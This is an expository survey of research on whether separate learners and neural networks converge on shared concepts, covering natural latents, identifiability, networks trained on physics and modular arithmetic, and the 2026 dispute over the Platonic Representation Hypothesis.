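The flips are independent once the coin's bias is known, so the bias is an exact mediator. By the theorem, the bias therefore nearly determines the majority. Wentworth and Lorell's general formula, which adds the mediation error to twice the redundancy error, limits the remaining uncertainty to at most 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, so using the separate error for each batch lowers this limit to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

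A majority of heads does not determine the bias, which could be 60% or 90%, so the majority is far from being a mediator. The bias comes closer to having both properties. According to *Approximately deterministic natural latents*, the bias of a die, stated to a reasonable precision, is approximately natural over two batches of 1,000 rolls. It is both the smallest summary of what either batch reveals about the other and the largest piece of information that one can calculate from each batch separately.

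### How often natural latents exist

The phrase "to a reasonable precision" obscures how few pairs of quantities in the world meet the exact conditions. A redundant latent requires f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) to be equal with certainty, so some strict rule must link X₁ and X₂. For the latent to also be a mediator, that rule must account for their entire connection.

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a post from June 2026, makes the point with three measures from information theory. The *extractable* information, which Peter Gács and János Körner defined in 1973, is the size of the largest latent that each part determines alone. *Mutual information* is the number of bits each part reveals about the other. Aaron Wyner's measure, from 1975, is the smallest number of bits about the two parts that any mediator can carry. The measures never decrease in that order, and an exact natural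 latent exists only if all three are equal. For the lamps they are:

| How often the lamps differ | Extractable | Mutual information | Simplest mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.5% of the time | 0 bits | 0.955 bits | 0.995 bits |
| 10% of the time | 0 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.873 bits |

Extractable information falls to zero when every combination of lamp states is possible. If the left lamp can be lit while the right is dark, f₁(lit) must equal f₂(dark). The other combinations force the remaining values to be equal too, so both functions must always return the same constant. Even very rare faults have this effect, although they hardly change how well one lamp predicts the other.

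The theory therefore has to rely on approximate natural latents, and there is a limit to how good they can be. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* imagines Alice and Bob watching a room through cameras in opposite corners. The *remainder* of a latent for one camera is the information about the latent that the other camera would still add. For any latent over any pair of views,

sum of the two remainders = information the latent carries about the views − mutual information + connection it leaves unexplained

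For the lamps that differ 10% of the time, Alice's switch leaves nothing unexplained, so its remainders total 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits, or 0.171 bits per lamp.

When the two views have a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the best exact mediator has a remainder of ½ log₂(1 + r) bits per view. At a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.29 bits, more than the 0.21 bits the views share. The remainder approaches half a bit as the correlation approaches 1, but it is zero if the views are identical. A latent that leaves some of the dependence between the views unexplained can do better, but for nearly identical views at least one of its errors is still about a fifth of a bit.

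The same half bit appears with the biased die. If Alice and Bob have equally long runs of rolls, adding Bob's run to Alice's halves the variance of her estimate, a gain of half a bit regardless of the runs' length. This matters little in practice, because two people who had each flipped the same coin a million times would usually agree on its bias to within about a tenth of a percentage point, which is close enough for most purposes. The loss is serious for loosely connected views, where the remainder can be larger than everything the views share.

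### What the two learners must already agree on

The translation theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, by the theory's originators, shows that near-agreement is not always enough.

In their counterexample, a channel receives a million random bits and sends out a million. The output is a copy of the input if the channel works and unrelated to it if the channel is broken. Alice assigns a probability of 2^(−50) to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working. About 50 bits of evidence would move either of them to the other's view, which is tiny compared with the million-bit messages. Yet Alice's approximate natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty, so hers cannot be a function of his.

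How much this counts against the theory is debatable. Fifty bits is little next to a million, but Alice is practically certain that the output will match the input and Bob is practically certain that it won't, so it would be odd to say they predict alike. A commenter on the post argues that concepts should sometimes change drastically after a little evidence, as when one clever experiment decides between two theories of how the brain works. The originators also describe noisier latents for Alice and Bob. These still differ by about a million bits, but their values have nearly the same implications for both of them, to within about 100 bits.

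The learners must also agree on how to divide the observables, because the same distribution can have different natural latents under different divisions. For example, suppose four lamps are arranged in a square. The two on the left always match, the two on the right always match, and the left pair is independent of the right pair. If Alice and Bob divide the square into top and bottom, the natural latent consists of two bits, one for the left pair and one for the right. If they divide it into left and right, the halves are independent and the natural latent is empty. The theorem gives no basis for choosing a division.

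According to *Condensation and relevance*, both this theory and a related one start from a few "given variables" that the learners already share, such as the readings of scientific instruments. People can agree on instruments, but a learner that had grown up with grue and bleen might divide its observations into different variables, and the theorem would then not apply. The assumption that learners share these variables plays a similar role to the shared reference machine in premise 3, but it is a weaker assumption.

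### What a preference for simplicity could add

The proof does not rely on simplicity. Alice and Bob could measure program length on very different machines, and a natural latent in her model would still translate into his. Where such a latent exists, learners can share a concept even if premises 2 and 3 are both false.

A preference for simplicity can still remove surplus concepts. Bob might believe in Alice's switch and also in a second switch that affects nothing. By the theorem, her latent is a function of his, but not the other way round. If he preferred the mediator that takes the fewest bits to specify, he would drop the second switch, because every mediator determines the natural latent and so none can take fewer bits. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to develop natural latents for this reason. Their argument doesn't require a reference machine, since the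 size of a latent in bits depends only on probabilities.

Without a natural latent, the kind of simplicity the learners prefer matters again. When the lamps differ 10% of the time, Alice's switch and Bob's left lamp each take 1 bit to specify, so they tie on that measure. Wyner's measure counts only the information a latent gives about the lamps, which is 0.873 bits for Alice's switch and 1 bit for Bob's left lamp. It therefore favours Alice, while a count of entities still favours Bob.

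Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* adds a different requirement, that a learner should organise its information efficiently. *Condensation*, a review of the theory, finds its goals and methods similar to those of natural latents. A learner stores its information in separate parts and records which observables each part helps to reconstruct. To describe a group of observables, it must retrieve every part linked to any of them, which takes at least as many bits as the group's entropy. If two learners reach this minimum for every group, their concepts correspond. A result that *Research directions in condensation* calls the "objectivity theorem" covers learners that come close to the minimum.

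Applied to the unreliable lamps, the theory gives these costs in bits:

| Model | Left lamp alone | Right lamp alone | Both lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's switch | 1.298 | 1.298 | 1.596 |
| Bob's left lamp | 1 | 1.469 | 1.469 |
| Carol's right lamp | 1.469 | 1 | 1.469 |
| Lowest conceivable | 1 | 1 | 1.469 |

Alice stores 1 bit for the switch and 0.298 bits for each lamp's faults. Bob stores 1 bit for the left lamp and 0.469 bits for the right lamp's copying errors, so he uses more bits whenever he needs only the right lamp. None of the three models reaches the minimum in every column. Bob's is best for a learner that often describes the left lamp, and Carol's is best for one that often describes the right. Two learners that value efficiency equally could therefore choose different latents because they use them for different things.

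### Identifiability in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem under the name *identifiability*. A latent variable is identifiable within a class of models if every model in the class that matches the distribution of the data contains that variable, apart from harmless changes such as relabelling.

The best-known negative result concerns *disentangled representations*, which give each independent factor behind the data, such as an object's size or position, its own coordinate. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can find such a representation from arbitrary unlabelled data without an inductive bias.

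A simple case shows why. Suppose two independent factors z₁ and z₂ both follow a standard bell curve, and some function turns them into a picture. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These two mixtures are also independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. A second model could start from u₁ and u₂, undo the mixing, and generate pictures with exactly the same probabilities. A representation that is disentangled for one model is entangled for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not break this tie, and compares the theorem with a result on separating mixed signals that Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen published in 1999.

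This is consistent with the translation theorem. Each pair of factors is a function of the other, so both hold the same information, and if one pair is a natural latent, so is the other. The theorem does not determine how a shared latent divides into separate concepts. Two learners could both fully represent an object's size and position, even if one of them had no variable for size.

Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility that disentanglement could work in practice. They called for researchers to make two kinds of bias explicit: one in the model, to favor particular solutions, and one in the data, to make those solutions match the true factors. Much of the work since then has looked for assumptions strong enough to identify the factors but weak enough to be realistic.

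One option is to compare different kinds of data. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) shows that hidden concepts are identifiable if the data come from sufficiently diverse classes, with no assumption about the form of the model. When the classes are only partly diverse, local comparisons between them still identify some concepts. *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) extends results of this kind from data in discrete steps to processes that change continuously, using shifts in the random part of the motion.

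*Interaction Asymmetry* relies instead on an assumption that resembles a simplicity prior. Parts of the same concept may affect the data in complicated combinations, but different concepts may interact only in simpler ways. At the strictest level, each pixel of an image depends on only one object. At the next level, several objects can affect a pixel, but their effects add up. The paper proves that this asymmetry makes the concepts identifiable, and recommends penalising a network both for the capacity of its latent representation and for interactions between concepts. The penalty can break ties between networks that fit the data equally well, but a network will learn the true concepts only if the world has the assumed structure, and networks trained with different penalties could still learn different concepts.

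*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) applies this approach to language models. It assumes that a single set of hidden concepts generated the text, and shows that a network trained to predict the next word represents those concepts under two further conditions. The possible next words must be diverse enough, and the preceding text must leave almost no doubt about the concepts' values. The network's internal representation f(x) of a text x is then approximately

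f(x) ≈ A × (log-probabilities of the concepts' values, given x) + b

where A is a matrix of mixing weights and b is a fixed list of numbers. Two models that met the conditions could have different values of A and b, so they would hold the same concepts in different mixtures. The condition on the preceding text is close to redundancy, since it requires the observed words to determine the concept. It fails for a sentence that remains ambiguous in its context, so the result gives no assurance that two models represent such a sentence in terms of the same concepts.

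## Whether networks trained on the same physics find the same theory

Physicists have more than one complete theory of the same motions, so they can check whether networks that make the same predictions also learn the same theory. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained up to 1,000 neural networks on simulated springs, pendulums and other systems, and examined which of two textbook theories each network resembled after training.

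### Two theories of one spring

The Hamiltonian and Lagrangian formulations of mechanics both derive motion from a single function of a system's state, instead of from forces. Let T be the kinetic energy, which comes from movement, and V the potential energy, which comes from position, as in a stretched spring. The *Hamiltonian* is the sum T + V and the *Lagrangian* is the difference T − V. Each has its own rule for turning the function S into an acceleration. In one dimension, with position x and velocity y, the rules are

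Hamiltonian: acceleration = −S_x

Lagrangian: acceleration = (S_x − S_xy × y) / S_yy

Here S_x is the rate at which S changes with x. S_xy and S_yy are the rates at which S_x and S_y change with y. (Strictly, the Hamiltonian rule uses momentum instead of velocity, but for an everyday object with a mass of 1 the two are equal.)

For a mass of 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, T is y²/2 and V is x²/2. The Hamiltonian rule gives an acceleration of −x. Under the Lagrangian rule, S_x is −x, S_xy is 0 and S_yy is 1, so the acceleration is also −x and the two theories tie completely.

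### A menu of 172 terms

In Fu and colleagues' design, a small network learns a function S for each physical system, and a final layer shared by all the systems turns S into an acceleration. The shared layer learns how to do this by adjusting the weights on 172 candidate terms. Each term is x, y, S_x or S_y, multiplied by up to two of the second derivatives S_xx, S_yy and S_xy or their inverses. Four terms have no multiplier, 24 have one and 144 have two. Training penalises large weights and contributions, which encourages short formulas.

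One network trained only on the spring predicted the motion well but used 42 terms in its formula, although −x needs only one. For a spring, S_xx, S_yy and S_xy can all be constants, which makes dozens of terms proportional to x, and any combination of them that sums to −x works.

Fu and colleagues then added harder systems one at a time: a pendulum, a gravitational problem, a spring at speeds near that of light (the relativistic oscillator) and two invented variants of it. The networks then combined fewer terms, because a term that can replace −x for a spring usually doesn't work for other systems. Even after six systems, they still used more than six terms on average. The Lagrangian rule needs only two, so the penalty on weights had not produced the shortest formula available.

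Fu and colleagues classified each network by fitting its S with a combination c₁T + c₂V. S resembles a Hamiltonian if c₁ and c₂ have the same sign, and a Lagrangian if the signs differ. More than 90% of the networks trained only on the spring or the pendulum were Hamiltonian in form, but the population shifted to the Lagrangian form as the harder systems were added to the training.

Another test measured how well the terms a network used could reproduce each rule. The scores are R² values, where 1 is a perfect fit, averaged over the networks that predicted accurately.

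| System | Lagrangian fit | Hamiltonian fit |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic oscillator | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented variant | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Second invented variant | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Double pendulum | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, separates the two theories clearly. The relativistic oscillator hardly separates them at all.

### Whether the networks agree

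Fu and colleagues answer the question in their title with a qualified yes. Their main evidence comes from 50 networks trained on each system separately. For each network, they recorded how much each of the 172 terms contributed to the prediction at 512 data points, then extracted the single pattern that accounted for most of the variation. These patterns correlated strongly across networks.

That correlation would appear even if the networks had learned different theories. If one network predicted the spring's motion with the Hamiltonian term −S_x and another with the Lagrangian term S_x/S_yy, the correlation between the terms would be exactly 1, because both equal −x at every data point. Fu and colleagues report in an appendix that, for the four simplest systems, the main pattern is mostly the true acceleration. The correlation therefore shows little more than that the networks learned to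 predict acceleration, as they were trained to.

The 90% majority for the Hamiltonian is better evidence of a shared bias. The term −S_x depends only on V, so a network that relied on it could have learned T + V, V − T or V alone and predicted the spring equally well. Since the data do not favour T + V, the preference for it must come from something the networks share, such as their design or training penalties.

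The later turn to the Lagrangian has a simpler explanation, which is that the Hamiltonian rule needs momentum but the networks received velocity. In a double pendulum, or near the speed of light, momentum is not a fixed multiple of velocity, so the rule gives wrong accelerations even with the true energy. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a Hamiltonian theory cannot fit well in their coordinates, while a Lagrangian one still fits perfectly, and that the turn is therefore not very surprising. In the gravitational problem, however, momentum and velocity coincide and both rules are exact, so something else must have contributed to the turn there.

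The networks shared an architecture, a menu of terms and a set of coordinates, and differed mainly in their seeds, so most possible sources of disagreement were absent. Fu and colleagues suggest that there may be no third description of mechanics to find, but their menu only allowed theories built from a single function and its derivatives. The networks also put more emphasis on terms involving S_x and y when they trained on the harder systems first, so learners that see the same systems in a different order may favour different terms.

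### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A general-purpose network has no such menu. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, solely to predict the next positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had predicted that nothing moves.

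Force never appears in such data. It is a latent variable of Newton's theory, in which the pull between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To see whether the network had anything equivalent, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the force (*fine-tuning*) and used a formula-searching program to summarise its answers for new cases. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same program found Newton's law all five times from the answers of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

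Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*, which infers a network's assumptions from how it generalises after seeing very little data. It works as follows:

1. Choose a theory and list the states it distinguishes. For a counter that moves along a row of five squares, the state is the square it is on.
2. Make 100 small data sets in which the label depends only on the state. For example, give each square a label of 0 or 1 at random.
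3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the trained network on each data set.
4. Compare the copies' answers on new inputs. From the first square, "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to the second square, so a network that generalises by square will label them alike.

One score, for *respecting* states, is high if inputs with the same state get the same answer. The other, for *distinguishing* states, is high if inputs with different states tend to get different answers. Both are necessary because a network that always answered 0 would respect every state without distinguishing any of them.

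Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to the row of squares and to the board game Othello, where the network's only input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. They compared five architectures, including Mamba and Mamba-2, newer designs that maintain a memory from step to step as recurrent networks do. A score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is uninformative.

| Architecture | Squares: respects | Squares: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
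|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All five networks predicted legal moves at least 99% of the time in both tasks, but they generalised differently. The LSTM followed the squares most closely and the transformer least. In Othello, the transformer treated identical boards most consistently but was worse than most at telling different boards apart. Training on the game had made it worse at this, since a transformer fine-tuned from random weights did better, scoring 0.84.

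All five architectures were more likely to confuse two states if both allowed the same next moves, as the three middle squares of the row do. In Othello, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. Learners with different architectures can therefore divide up the world in the same wrong way. A likely cause is their shared task, since predicting a legal next move does not require knowing the whole board.

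For orbits, where states vary continuously, Vafa and colleagues compared the network's predictions with those of a model given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones. A separate transformer trained only on pairs of bodies with comparable masses did no better.

### Whether fine-tuning destroys the evidence

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so the test could damage what it is meant to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that it did. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a *linear probe*, which estimates a physical quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. On systems outside the training range, the probe recovered inverse-square gravity with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation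 could fall to about 0.05.

Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment and found that fine-tuning led the network to discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and to rely on constants such as mass. This fits the strange formulas that Vafa and colleagues obtained, since three of the five contain a mass but no distance.

But a successful linear probe shows only that the information is present. Many quantities may be readable from the same activations, and Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe cannot show which of them the network uses. A network could contain a good estimate of the force and still predict orbits by some other method. Both tests' results can therefore be correct, because the probe detects what a network encodes and the other test measures how it generalises to a new task.

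### Design changes that lead to Kepler or to Newton

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force. Both accounts predict the path of a single planet around its sun equally well. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that small changes to a transformer determine which account it learns.

They began with how Vafa and colleagues' network received positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, and the network started with no information about which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, a linear probe for a coordinate reached an R² of only 0.86. A network without an accurate map of positions cannot calculate distances reliably, so it cannot calculate an inverse-square force either. Using fewer symbols improves the map, and giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers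 removes the need to learn one.

Plain numbers also let small errors build up from one prediction to the next, which often sent the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that used plain numbers predicted better than those that used symbols, whatever the amount of training data, but they still did not learn Newton's theory.

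The change that mattered most for that was to the number of past positions the network could see. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so a network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

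| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse's dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a network becomes Newtonian when it sees a short stretch of the past and Keplerian when it sees a long one. The scores of 0.9 should be interpreted with some care, because each network also contains a fair approximation of the other theory's quantities. The force and the ellipse both depend on the same positions, so probing a network that uses one will partly recover the other. Linear probes also detect only the quantities that researchers test for.

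The experiment is still a clear case of design breaking a tie. Two positions are enough in principle to work out the ellipse, since the sun's pull was equally strong in every simulation, but the short window made this less convenient. Predictive success did not favour Newton, because the Keplerian networks made smaller errors. Liu and colleagues expect a Newtonian network to do better in situations unlike its training data, but this is speculation. They also chose a window of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more, and a researcher facing an unknown law would not have that guidance.

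### Adding numbers on a circle

Arithmetic with a limited set of numbers allows a stricter comparison. Addition *modulo 59* keeps only the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs. If only the answers count as observations, no observation can distinguish two networks that get every answer right.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that such networks can use different methods. The ones they analysed in detail placed the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Some appeared to add the angles of the two numbers, a method already known from work by Neel Nanda and colleagues. This is now called the *clock* algorithm. Others averaged the two points to get their midpoint, which Zhong and colleagues named the *pizza* algorithm. On a 12-hour face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both equal 4, and their midpoints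 lie on the same line through the centre. Each such line corresponds to one answer.

The difference appears in the scores that the networks give to each candidate answer c for the sum of a and b. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, then

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On the 12-hour face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In a network that was 100% accurate when intact, one circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

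Zhong and colleagues could switch between the algorithms by adjusting how freely a transformer used attention. More attention led to the clock and less to the pizza, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed more attention to reach the clock. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues checked one step of the pizza algorithm, the doubling of an angle, only by listing a layer's outputs for all possible inputs. The study therefore set out to explain how the layer performs that step.

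Two replies from 2025 dispute that the algorithms are really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) see both as versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Since 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors like this, but each circle in a network can still narrow the answer down to a group of candidates, and several circles together leave only one. They prove that five circles chosen at random have a 90% chance of giving the right answer a lead of at least a tenth of the maximum score.

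Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. "Adds modulo 59" describes every accurate network, while a full list of weights would differ between almost any two networks trained from different seeds. McCracken and colleagues propose a description between these extremes. It implies that the number of circles should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and they confirmed this prediction in networks of several designs.

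*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and found that the activations of both the clock and pizza designs arrange pairs of numbers in a disc, as the pizza algorithm requires. This was true even of a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock. The two designs still show statistically significant differences, but the size of those differences depends on the measure. On a scale where 0 means identical, the designs were 0.03 apart in which inputs activated their neurons most, but 0.78 apart on a measure that Zhong and colleagues had devised to separate them.

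Both replies concern networks that use circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust finding across many studies, but only 34% of the accurate one-layer transformers in Zhong and colleagues' experiments passed their strict test for a circle. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found one design that differs from the rest. A network that receives the two numbers side by side, without first adding or averaging them, arranges the pairs on a *torus*, the surface of a ring. The researchers regard this as a fuller form of the same solution, because the disc is a projection of the torus. But the torus also records which number came first, and that order can't be recovered from the disc. The torus network therefore has a variable that the others lack, even though all of them give the same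 answers.

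## Whether large models converge on the same representations

Large models differ from one another in more ways than the physics and arithmetic networks did, because companies train them with different designs, on different data and for different purposes. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the models' representations are nevertheless converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. On this view, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same events, and a model that learns from enough of either will recover the structure of those events. This is premise 4 applied to large models, and Huh and colleagues propose a shared preference for simplicity as one cause of the convergence.

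### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks represented images in more similar ways. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models, even though the language models were trained only on text.

One proposed cause of convergence is the number of tasks. A network that only has to tell day from night can use average brightness, but fewer representations work for one that must also name objects and judge distances. Another proposed cause is model size. If there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it, so two large models are more likely to end up with the same one.

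Neither cause rules out needless differences between models. Two models can give the same output for every training example and still represent it differently, and a billion-parameter model has room for very complicated representations. Huh and colleagues suggest that simplicity bias prevents such differences. They argue that deep networks tend to find simple fits to the data and that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. As models grow, the set of solutions they reach should therefore shrink.

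Much of the evidence cited for simplicity bias is about functions, meaning which outputs go with which inputs, but the argument for convergence depends on a preference among representations. The clock and pizza networks give the same answers, so a preference among functions can't explain why a network would use one method and not the other.

Weight decay can break ties between networks that give the same outputs. Suppose a network with two weights multiplies its input by *a* to get an internal representation, then multiplies that by *b* to get its output. The weights *a* = 1, *b* = 1 give the same output as *a* = 10, *b* = 0.1, but the larger *a* spreads the internal values ten times as far apart. Weight decay penalises *a*² + *b*², which is 2 for the equal weights and 100.01 for the unequal ones, so it favours the equal weights. In a larger network, each direction of the representation can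 be stretched by a different amount, which can change which inputs are closest together.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, tested this on linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, none of 48 pairs of separately trained networks agreed closely on neighbours or distances, however many examples they had. With weight decay, pairs reliably agreed closely from 4,096 examples upward. Very small starting weights had the same effect. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites a related proof that, in deep linear networks, the implicit bias of SGD is enough to make representations converge.

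These results are the best support for the simplicity argument, but each pair of networks had the same design and penalty, so premise 3 was true by construction. Strengthening two learners' biases makes them converge only if both biases favour the same solution. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's convolutional networks and transformers followed different rules, each the simpler one for that design. Strengthening those biases would make the two designs disagree more consistently.

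Huh and colleagues' own proof of convergence does not use simplicity. It concerns *contrastive* learners, which learn to tell observations that occur close together from observations picked at random. Such a learner does best when the similarity between the representations of a and b is, up to a constant,

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

If gulls appear in 10% of scenes overall but in 40% of scenes near a harbour, the ratio is 4 and the similarity is 2 bits. Suppose a camera and a written log each record every event in their own one-to-one code. The words for gulls and harbours then occur together exactly as often as the pictures do, so learners trained on either record arrive at the same table of similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that the proof does not strictly cover such cases.

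### Agreement on neighbours and on distances

Researchers compare two networks by giving them the same inputs and checking which inputs each network represents similarly. They can't compare activations directly because the networks may have different numbers of units.

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* takes the k inputs closest to each input in one network, does the same in the other, and reports the average share that appears in both lists. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses the sizes of the similarities as well. For each network, the researcher subtracts the average representation and tabulates the similarity of every pair of inputs. If the two tables are K and L, then

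CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Both measures range from 0 to 1, but they can give very different results. Suppose two networks each place six inputs along a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Rose | Tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for k = 1 is perfect. But CKA is only 0.25, because A puts vehicles between animals and flowers, while B puts animals in the middle. The overlap also depends on k. It falls to one half for k = 2 because no input has the same second-nearest neighbour in both networks.

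Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, measuring how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours the two models shared. The best overlap was 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, where chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

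### The dispute of 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026) that part of the reported convergence was an artefact of model size. The CKA of two unrelated networks rises with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, so wide models look more alike by chance. Deep models do too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and two 40-layer models have 1,600 pairs compared with 100 for two 10-layer models.

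To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right images, found the best-matching layers again, and repeated this many times. If c is the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, then

calibrated score = (observed score − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if this is negative

Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

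Two months later, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questioned the agreement on neighbours as well. In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models will find it. In a collection of millions, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the overlap between vision and language models for k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still thousands of times the chance level, but far below the overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 between two vision models or two language models on the larger collections. Longer captions improved the match only up to 100–250 words. Language and vision models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

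In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied to Gröger and colleagues that the important contrast is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. As a global measure that ignores distances, they used the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Agreement on these links survived calibration and generally rose with model size, but it weakened when they also required the links to have similar lengths.

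Shi and colleagues' October paper disputes both results. In the toy example, the trees of A and B share three of their five links, and each of those three joins an input to its nearest neighbour. About 88% of the shared links in the real models did the same, so the tree mostly repeats the neighbour measure.

Their objection to the calibration is more serious. Each layer has its own chance level for CKA, and the top score in a shuffled run tends to come from the layers where chance scores are highest, even if the real match is elsewhere. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, and a larger one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. The calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.20, so the larger model now scores lower. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where raw scores grew faster than the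 threshold, the correlation barely changed. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested.

Global convergence is therefore still an open question. Some of these families had only three model sizes, too few for a reliable trend, and the direction of the trend also depended on how the researchers prepared the activations. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values. Without clipping, the trends in one family reversed for both CKA and neighbour overlap.

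Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a reason why objects might have the same nearest neighbours in different networks even when the distances differ. In their model, a representation is a weighted sum of an object's attributes plus noise. An object has the same attributes in every network, but the weights differ. A zebra and a horse share so many attributes that almost any weighting puts them close together, while the distance from a zebra to a barcode depends heavily on how much weight a network gives to stripes.

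### Trained and untrained networks

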